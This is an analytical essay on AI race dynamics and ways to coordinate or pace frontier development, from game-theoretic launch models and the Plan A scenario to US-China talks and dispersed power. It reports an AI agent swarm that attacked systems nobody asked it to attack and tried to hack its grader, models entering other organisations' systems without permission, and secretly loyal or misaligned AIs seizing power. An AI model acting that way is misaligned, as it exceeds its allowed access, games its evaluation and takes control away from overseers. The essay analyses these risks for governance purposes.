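All these dates are for a planner who can decide when superintelligence arrives. A company or government in a race can't decide that alone. If it waits 9.5 years for the risk to fall to 19%, but a rival launches after two years, everyone faces the rival's risk of about 41%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models the last stage of such a race, where either of two states can launch first and a catastrophe would harm both equally.

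Suppose two rival states can each launch an advanced AI, with a 60% chance that the launch is safe. A safe launch is worth 100 to the state that launches and nothing to its rival, and each state loses 200 in a catastrophe. A state can expect $0.6\times100-0.4\times200=-20$ if it launches and $-80$ if its rival does. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but each would rather launch than let the other do so. This preference remains even if the catastrophe is ten times worse, because the extra loss is the same whoever launches, so launching first is still better by 60. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states launch despite expecting a loss.

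This gets worse when a state believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks the rival has only a 50% chance of launching safely, the advantage of going first rises from 60 to 80. With the worse catastrophe, it rises to 260. The leaders who fear disaster most may therefore be the most eager to launch first, if they also believe they are the most careful.

Tan's result doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, but only because Tan assumes that the rival is about to launch anyway. If the rival might wait, the game becomes a trust dilemma, like the Trust world in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In Tan's model, an agreement to split the prize equally would also remove the reason to go first.

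Without an agreement, a leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Waiting a year would cut a 50% launch risk to 45% if safety research reduced it by a continuous 10% a year, or to about 27% at the rate Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Once the lead is gone, the most impatient developer sets the launch date for everyone. For example, a government that feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to about 9%, even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

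## How coordinated development would work

Coordinated development would prevent the most impatient developer from determining when everyone else launches. To coordinate, separate developers could follow common safety rules, governments could agree on a limit to how capable any AI may become, or countries could move all frontier work into one international project.

### Rules, a ceiling or a single project

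Of the ways to coordinate, common rules would change the least. *Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and the others pause similar work too. They resume once they understand the danger and have taken precautions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law. A careful company could then pause without falling behind. But until a model fails a test, every company can work as fast as it likes, and a company that expects its model to fail has a reason not to test thoroughly.

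A shared ceiling on ability applies even when the tests find nothing wrong. Governments raise it once they are satisfied with how models at the current level behave. A company gains little by reaching the ceiling first, because its rivals catch up before the ceiling rises, and then they all compete on price and reliability. Because ability is difficult to measure, governments can't limit it directly. They would have to limit the size of training runs instead, as in the draft treaty, and raise the limit in small steps with tests in between.

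The main argument for a single project is that it would create fewer chances for a disaster. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of building an AI that causes a global catastrophe, the combined risk is 23%. A joint project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as any one of them to exceed that, and it would have no competitors to race against. However, developers who use similar methods probably make similar mistakes. If one developer's failure meant that all five would fail, the combined risk would be only 5%, and merging them would reduce it only by ending the race. A single project would also lack rivals with a reason to point out its flaws, and whoever controlled it might gain control over much more than AI.

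Governments considered something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, when the Baruch Plan proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it tested its own in 1949. A joint AI project has the same problem of who acts first, since the other members have the most to fear until the leader gives up its advantage, which is more than anyone else has to give up.

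The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that governments agree to hold a global convention once AI reaches a threshold near the start of an intelligence explosion. Delegates would write treaties for what came next. It makes sense to agree to the convention early, while no country knows how strong its position will be. But the convention would have to come with a pause, and even then delegates might have only weeks to settle questions that usually take negotiators years.

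| Design | Human control | Existential risk | Wasted resources | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Companies set their own pace until a test fails | Falls if tests catch dangerous models in time | Rivals still duplicate work | Customers keep their choice of models and get better ones quickly |
| Shared ceiling | Governments set the pace together | Falls further if nobody can get past the ceiling in secret | Less reason to rush, but inspections cost money | The most advanced benefits arrive later |
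| Single project | One body sets the pace | No race, but one mistake can affect everybody | Least duplication, perhaps too few approaches | Depends on how members share the gains |

### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a shared ceiling in more detail than any other proposal here. The project tests the policy by writing out how it might unfold. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication that interviewed the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this method "scenario scrutiny". The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by someone who wrote parts of the scenario, the American government makes only good choices in it, while everyone else acts as they naturally would and tries to thwart America when that benefits them.

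In the late 2020s, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that AI is out of control. The United States can't slow down alone without letting China catch up, so the president proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. According to the essay, the monitoring technology would be ready in one or two years.

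From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models under the ceiling, which both governments raise together and at the same rate. The companies can sell to customers worldwide. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. They become observers with little real say. This is probably more than a race would leave them, but they would depend on the two governments continuing to be generous.

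In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising at about the level of the top human geniuses. The plan relies mainly on containing these AIs in secure, closely monitored data centres, so they don't have to be perfectly aligned. The ceiling stays there because nobody involved expects containment to work on a superintelligence. Enormous numbers of AIs then work on alignment, beginning with how to make their own research trustworthy.

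Plan A and the halt that Scher and colleagues want differ mainly over this step. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could trust alignment research by AIs that might be misaligned. Whether they are right depends a lot on the kind of research. A person or a simple program can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, but it is much harder to check an argument that a new kind of mind will behave well once it has real power, and that argument matters most. The essay's best case is that researchers could eventually replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind that they can prove things about.

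Around 2040, when everyone is very confident in the AIs, governments hand them what the essay calls the "sovereignty layer". Political leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after. The essay says this timing is for the sake of the story, and that by then people could safely delay the explosion until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

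The plan gives people firm control over the pace of AI development for a decade, then has them give up control over the decisions that matter most. Giving up that control protects everybody from a reckless leader if the AIs are aligned, but if they are subtly misaligned, nobody can take the weapons back. The arrangement would also be very close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though presidents and parliaments would still exist.

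### Growth and sharing

The scenario's economic figures are assumptions. According to a footnote quoted by a reader under the project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. By the middle of the decade, only 8% of Americans do paid work. In 2033 the government starts paying everyone a "citizen's dividend" of \$25,000 a year, which rises to \$1.6 million by 2035.

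The dividend grows eightfold each year because the scenario ties it to the production of computing power. The scenario also adjusts the dollar amounts for a steep fall in most prices. People who received \$1.6 million by this measure could buy a huge amount of AI labour, but they couldn't all buy houses by the sea. The case for the deal depends on AI below the level of superintelligence being valuable enough that waiting for the rest isn't a great sacrifice, not on figures this large.

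Fast growth also creates a new reason to race. If America's economy grew at a yearly rate $g_A$ and China's at $g_C$, America's size relative to China's would change over $t$ years by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1+g_A}{1+g_C}\right)^t.$$

If America's economy grew 3% a year and its rival's grew 2%, the ratio of America's economy to its rival's would rise by a factor of only 1.1 over ten years. At the essay's example rates of 150% and 100%, the factor would be about 9, enough for America to crush its rival without any breakthrough in AI. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The deal would begin with chips but eventually cover factories, laboratories and a large part of the world economy.

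### Why it takes ten years

Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths from 2030, 620 million people would die because of the delay at the current rate of 62 million a year. The number would be lower because the scenario's genius-level AIs cure many diseases during the delay. If they halved the death rate from 2035, 465 million people would die. About 8.5 billion people would be alive in 2030, so in that case, counting lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

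The essay gives four reasons for not waiting much longer. The agreement might collapse, a hidden project might eventually succeed, and better technology might put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers would also continue, though its author thinks waiting for decades would be justified if this were the only concern. These are good reasons to have an end date in mind, but not to choose 2040 in particular. If alignment turned out to be harder than expected, the two governments would have to choose between a risky launch and prolonging an agreement that might collapse.

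### What could break the deal

**Better algorithms.** A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that forecasters assume the way computers run AI will stay much the same. If it changes, counting today's chips may reveal little. Ordinary progress is also a problem. Suppose that building a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips when the deal begins, and that this number falls threefold each year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite. It would take 1,000 chips after a little over four years and 100 after a little over six, few enough to hide quite easily. If the number instead falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would reach those levels after about 14 and 20 years.

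The essay argues that governments can slow this progress a little with little effort, and should finish before it becomes a pressing problem, which it expects to take a few decades. That seems too relaxed unless the two governments keep the best algorithms inside the inspected data centres. They might manage this, since customers can use an AI without learning how its developer trained it. Legal AIs would also remain far more capable than a hidden project's, and could help find the project or defend against it.

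How much harm the collapse of Plan A's deal would do depends on when it happens. If the deal broke down in 2030, the two countries would return to something like today's race. If it broke down in 2037, each would have AIs as good as the best human researchers and could put all of them to work on superintelligence at once. The countries would know more about alignment by then, but they would have far less time to apply what they knew.

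The reasons for keeping the deal may also change. China joins partly because it is behind, and it loses that reason once the ceiling has made the two countries equal. America gives up a lead by joining, so it has a reason to leave from the first day. The essay's remedy is again for both sides to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Joint inspections would also help, because a country that wanted to break out would have to expel the inspectors first, which would give the other at least some warning.

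The essay assumes that America makes only good decisions. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, the blog that published it, called this a fantasy and asked which president could put such a deal together. The assumption is a deliberate device, and the essay offers two grounds for hope. Trustworthy AI forecasters could help voters and politicians choose better, and having a plan ready could matter when a crisis comes. The forecasters may help in the middle of the scenario, but the hardest political decision comes near the beginning, when the AIs are weaker and people have less reason to trust them. The second hope is more convincing, because governments do sometimes adopt ready-made plans in a crisis, though seldom in full.

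Another reader, commenting on the project's announcement, asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The government could take over the AI companies, which would be popular with voters who dislike them. The deal could survive this, because inspectors can audit a government's data centre as well as a company's. But Plan A would become two national projects under a common ceiling, with fewer developers to watch and much more power for the two governments.

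### Pacing enters politics

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company supported a much more modest kind of coordination. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work.

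Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timetable is his own judgement, but the evidence that companies don't fully control their agents is much stronger, and it isn't limited to OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

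Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order.

First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to this on its own. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and can do more than report what they find. Evaluators could lower the risk by catching problems early, with little downside for customers. They would not slow companies down by themselves, but they could check whether companies kept a later promise to slow down.

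The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. This would give people some control over the pace and might reduce rushed, duplicated spending, but customers would wait longer for better models. Unless China slowed down too, the agreement could last only as long as the democracies' lead over China, perhaps months.

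In the last step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Only this step could hold back the whole frontier for years, so most of the possible reduction in risk depends on it. The plan is also vaguest about this step. Amodei wants to keep America's lead and, in a later essay, its restrictions on selling chips to China. It is much less clear why China would help enforce an arrangement that kept it in second place than one that offered it a tie, as Plan A does.

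Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50%, how far the extra time lowers it depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is.

| How fast the risk falls | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 49% | 45% |
| 10% a year | 41% | 17% |
| 47% a year (the rate Gan takes from the AI Futures Project) | 14% | 0.1% |

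Two years would be very useful only if research moved quickly, and Amodei argues that it now would. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, whereas today's models show many of the faults researchers need to study. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late and has the same weakness, because the most informative models are also the hardest to contain.

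### How the other companies responded

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. A leader can gain by freezing a race, but a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leader first, and the companies behind it could use the time to catch up. The details would show whether a proposal was self-serving. For example, a rule that only a large company could afford to follow would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals.

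Anthropic itself doesn't seem to have slowed down. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. We would expect this from a company in a trust dilemma, which wants everyone to slow down but won't do so alone, and also from a company that didn't mean its calls for a slowdown.

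On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI.) They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". If the companies keep their word, the accord could improve their control over their systems, but none of its four oversight measures limits how fast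 they develop AI.

Agreeing to limit the pace may also be illegal. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on it, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under America's main antitrust law. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and cite the companies' public statements as evidence. Similar public opinions are weak evidence of an agreement. Still, there is good reason to ban such agreements, since competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are acting like a cartel, which harms their customers. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

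In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moves toward coordinated development by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By November, outside evaluators had begun working with the company. The speed limits, which would reduce the risk most, remain a proposal.

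The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, thinks a group of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, it calls for a United Nations process on verification, and for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give more countries a say in risks they share. But nearly all the frontier developers are in two countries, and a slow agreement among all countries could easily come too late to be useful, whereas a fast one between those two might not.

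### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited the United States in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on the Chinese side. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the two countries to "exchange views" on risks and benefits and to meet again by November. They contain no limits on AI and no inspections. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

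The channel could still lower the risk of war, though it wouldn't give either side any control over the pace of development. If a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set up basic safeguards. But according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Plan A has an American president persuading China to cooperate, whereas in Shenzhen Xi was the one asking for cooperation, at least in public.

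The most specific result is an agreement between Trump and Xi that AI shouldn't launch major military actions without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If both armies kept to it, it would preserve human control where a mistake could be deadliest and make an accidental war less likely. But an inspector can't easily tell whether a weapon still waits for human approval or a software update has allowed it to act alone. Human approval may also be a weak safeguard if an officer has only ten seconds to review an AI's recommendation.

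The two countries kept competing over chips that same week. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, America tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips and extended them to foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. The restrictions may lengthen America's lead, which would give it more time to be careful. But they also encourage China to duplicate an entire industry, which is expensive and would eventually make the chip supply harder to control jointly. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the two countries' fragile détente.

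By early December 2026, the companies had made voluntary promises about monitoring and audits, and the two governments had agreed to talk. Neither the companies nor the governments had accepted a binding limit on how fast AI improves. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle.

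## The case for many centres of power

A binding limit on AI needs an enforcer whose power reaches everywhere, and the enforcer could misuse that power. An agency able to shut down any data centre could target its critics' first and exempt its friends'. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the best-known argument for strong global governance, but he concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

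Other countries can help people living under a bad government by fighting it or by showing them a better alternative. An outside coalition defeated Nazi Germany, and East Germans could see on West German television how much better people lived across the border. The subjects of a world authority would have no outside government to compare it with or ask for help.

Suppose a government has a 0.5% chance each year of falling to a tyrant. If nobody could remove the tyrant, a single world authority would have a 39% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny within a century. If rebels or foreign rivals removed tyrants at a rate of 2% a year, the world would spend about a fifth of its time under tyranny in the long run, which would be awful but not permanent. With ten separate governments and no recoveries, about four would fall within a century, but the chance of all ten falling would be roughly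 one in 11,000. That chance is an underestimate, because an ideology can spread across borders and one tyranny can conquer another. Still, being able to recover from a bad government matters at least as much as avoiding one.

### Rulers who need nobody

Would-be dictators have always needed many people to obey them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city, but special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all 20 obey only about 1% of the time, though real commanders watch one another and so tend to obey or refuse together. But if the same AI model runs every unit, the plotter needs to control only that model.

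*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state who commands the army could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to him personally. An executive or engineer could train AIs to be secretly loyal to him, and those AIs could pass the loyalty on when they helped build their successors. Or a few people at a leading developer could keep its best model for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the armed forces.

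Having several developers helps against the last two. A rival with equally good models can look for hidden loyalties, and it can sell the public capabilities close to those the plotters are hoarding. It helps much less against a head of state. Ten countries with automated armies have ten leaders who could try to seize power, and military competition gives each of them a reason to automate sooner. So even if power is spread across many countries, it also needs to be spread within each one, through courts, legislatures and AIs that refuse unlawful orders.

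A human coup could also help an AI take over. As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out, plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have people monitor the AIs. If the AIs were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

### One Western project or several

Some people want Western governments to merge their countries' AI efforts into one project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared this with leaving several projects in place (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024).

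| Criterion | Likely effect of merging | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less, with no competing companies | Teams inside the project might race, and regulation could have slowed the companies anyway |
| Racing with China | Unclear; pooled chips might lengthen America's lead and leave time to pause | China might pool its own chips, and a bigger project might be slower and more bureaucratic |
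| Concentration of power | Much more | Legal limits, and private companies selling the project's models |
| Security against theft | Unclear; fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | Bigger, earlier attacks, while governments could also secure several projects |

A longer lead might not make a merged project more careful. If a government created it to beat China, pausing it at the critical moment would be politically difficult. The project's better security would probably work best against terrorists and small states, because China would try harder to steal from a bigger target.

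Competition's effect on power is easier to predict. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models widely and cheaply, and each has a reason to expose the others' misconduct. A single project could promise to share its models and accept outside oversight, but it wouldn't need to keep those promises to survive. Forethought knew of no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful enough.

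Forethought's tentative verdict is against merging. It depends partly on how dangerous AI is in the first place, and the researchers put the risk from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Suppose a merger cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger saves two points and isn't worth it. If it starts at 40%, the merger saves eight points and is well worth it. (Forethought doubts that the saving would be that large, since China would probably speed up.)

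If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit, so rising training costs would not necessarily settle the choice by forcing everyone into one project. Forethought also thinks that the quality of the arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several. A merged project with strong outside oversight could be safer than several companies under a careless government.

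### Making attacks fail

People could also try to protect themselves from dangerous technology, which wouldn't require a powerful authority. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls this defensive acceleration. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics in sewage, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make, and more secure software. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attacking is easy, people tend to end up under whoever is strong enough to protect them.

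Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid in an earlier decade. Air filters slow it down, pocket testers warn people when the virus is nearby, and it dies out although only 60% of people follow the basic precautions. This could happen if, for example, each case would normally infect four people, filters cut that to two, and masks and staying at home prevented 60% of the remaining infections. Each case would then infect only 0.8 others, and the outbreak would shrink without a world authority ordering anyone to act.

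This approach suits pandemics, cyberattacks and propaganda much better than some other threats. There may never be an affordable defence against nuclear weapons. Protective technology also does little for people who gradually lose influence because nobody needs their work, since there is no attack to stop. The objection Buterin found most compelling is that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, which is too soon to rebuild the world's defences. He answers that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, make a plague or manipulate people, and that each of these has a defence, but a superintelligence might find another method.

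Defensive acceleration also needs people to keep choosing it. According to *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, an online critique, the idea relies on a culture that rewards the right inventions, and that culture may have to outlive everyone who now supports it. Incentives often shape culture, and making weapons can be more profitable than making air filters.

Buterin would use liability law to change some incentives. He suggests making an AI's users and developers liable for the harm it does, and making companies liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company or a laboratory would then have a strong reason to improve its security. Liability wouldn't apply to armed forces, though, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence. He accepts that the world might also need a way to restrict AI in the worst case.

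### Trade between people with different values

Dispersed power might make the future better as well as less tyrannical. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a dictator would find that range, though some readers of their drafts thought he might, because superintelligent advisers would tell him what was good and he would want to do it. Good advice can correct factual mistakes, but people who start from different values may still reach different conclusions, and a dictator may not care what is good.

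They put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side thinks improve the world. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, however strange the beings who enjoy it. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

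Trade could also protect beings that most people ignore. If treating digital workers well cost their owners \$1 billion a year and was worth \$5 billion a year to a minority who cared about them, the minority could pay the owners \$2 billion a year to do it. Both groups would be better off, and so would the workers, if they can feel anything.

A dictator has little need to make such deals. If one person in a thousand has the right values, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of a thousand has a 63% chance. Rulers aren't chosen at random, though, and people who seize power are probably worse than average. Elected governments can also block trade, since a majority can ban what only a minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the ban on the drug MDMA in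 most rich countries. Someone who valued only pleasure might consider MDMA one of the best things money can buy.

Trade works less well between groups whose wants have no limit. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with their own favourite kind of mind have little to offer each other, because giving up any star is a loss to either group.

Threats like those Clifton fears between AIs could do more damage. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. If Bob gives in, he has fewer resources left for what he values. When harm takes fewer resources to produce than benefit, carrying out even a few threats could outweigh all the good done elsewhere. Suppose resources do 100 times as much harm when used to carry out threats as they do good when used for other things. If 1% of all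 resources goes into carrying out threats, the harm slightly outweighs the good done by the other 99%.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10%, partly because of the arguments in the essay. Protecting that gain would require an enforced rule against making threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. A world of many powers may therefore need at least one law that applies to all of them.

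### When one person is enough

Bostrom's opposing argument begins with a thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have made one with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the world's glass, and somebody would have started blowing up cities.

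Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which represents a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary enormously. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

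He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. Persuading half of them to change their minds would help little. Suppose devastation would take somewhere between one and ten thousand such people, and we consider each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number then lowers the chance of devastation by only about 7.5 percentage points.

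Bostrom thinks the general remedy is policing that can stop such people before they act, together with global governance that makes every state do its share. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At \$140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Leaving the job to separate states is risky, because one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Domestic surveillance also does nothing about dangers that come from states themselves, such as a new weapon that lets whoever strikes first win safely.

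Buterin objects that the centre is often the source of the risk, since governments have paid for some of the most dangerous research on viruses. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after a mob kills her father during China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of such people also limits this objection. If oppression raised their number from 4,000 to 8,000, the chance of devastation in the same example would rise by only about 7.5 percentage points, which strict policing might more than offset. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise and avoid the worst ones. Even an incomplete map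 would be useful, but it would do little about superintelligence, which companies are building on purpose.

Bostrom's argument justifies only an authority that prevents mass destruction, which nearly everyone opposes. That authority needn't control taxes, trade or schools. But an authority that can use cameras to spot somebody making a bomb can also use them to spot somebody planning a protest. Bostrom considers building such a surveillance system early and keeping it on standby, and he admits that this could make oppression more likely.

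### Sharing the brakes

Several designs aim to make it possible to stop AI without giving anyone the power to rule the world. Buterin describes industrial AI chips that shut down unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all sign a permit each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. He would aim to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at the critical moment, and would leave the mechanism out of consumer devices.

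The effect of a unanimity rule depends on which action needs consent. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, special inspections need it, so one guilty member can block enforcement. With Buterin's chips, all three bodies must agree to let AI continue, so any one of them can stop it. If each body had an independent 2% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, there would be about a 6% chance each year that at least one did and could shut everything down, perhaps to extort the rest. The chance that all three did, which would leave nobody to stop their AI, would be less than one in 100,000. A shutdown is also easier to recover from than a tyranny, though by then hospitals and power grids might depend on the chips.

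The design has gaps. Someone has to make sure factories build the mechanism into every chip, and the design doesn't cover older chips. Buterin himself calls it a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

Licensing several developers is another way to limit power. Forethought suggests that companies could compete but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Plan A's shared ceiling is similar. Forethought also suggests that a central project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and private companies would then adapt its models and sell them. A third suggestion is to make a leading developer sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year,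 the rivals would be about a year behind, which might be close enough in ordinary times but not during an intelligence explosion. Spreading powerful models also makes them easier to steal.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a collaboration between governments modelled on Intelsat, the American-led international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries would own shares in AGI as commercial infrastructure, and an American-led coalition would set the voting rules. Shared ownership would give other countries income and information, but America would still have most of the power if it had most of the votes and all of the data centres. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it.

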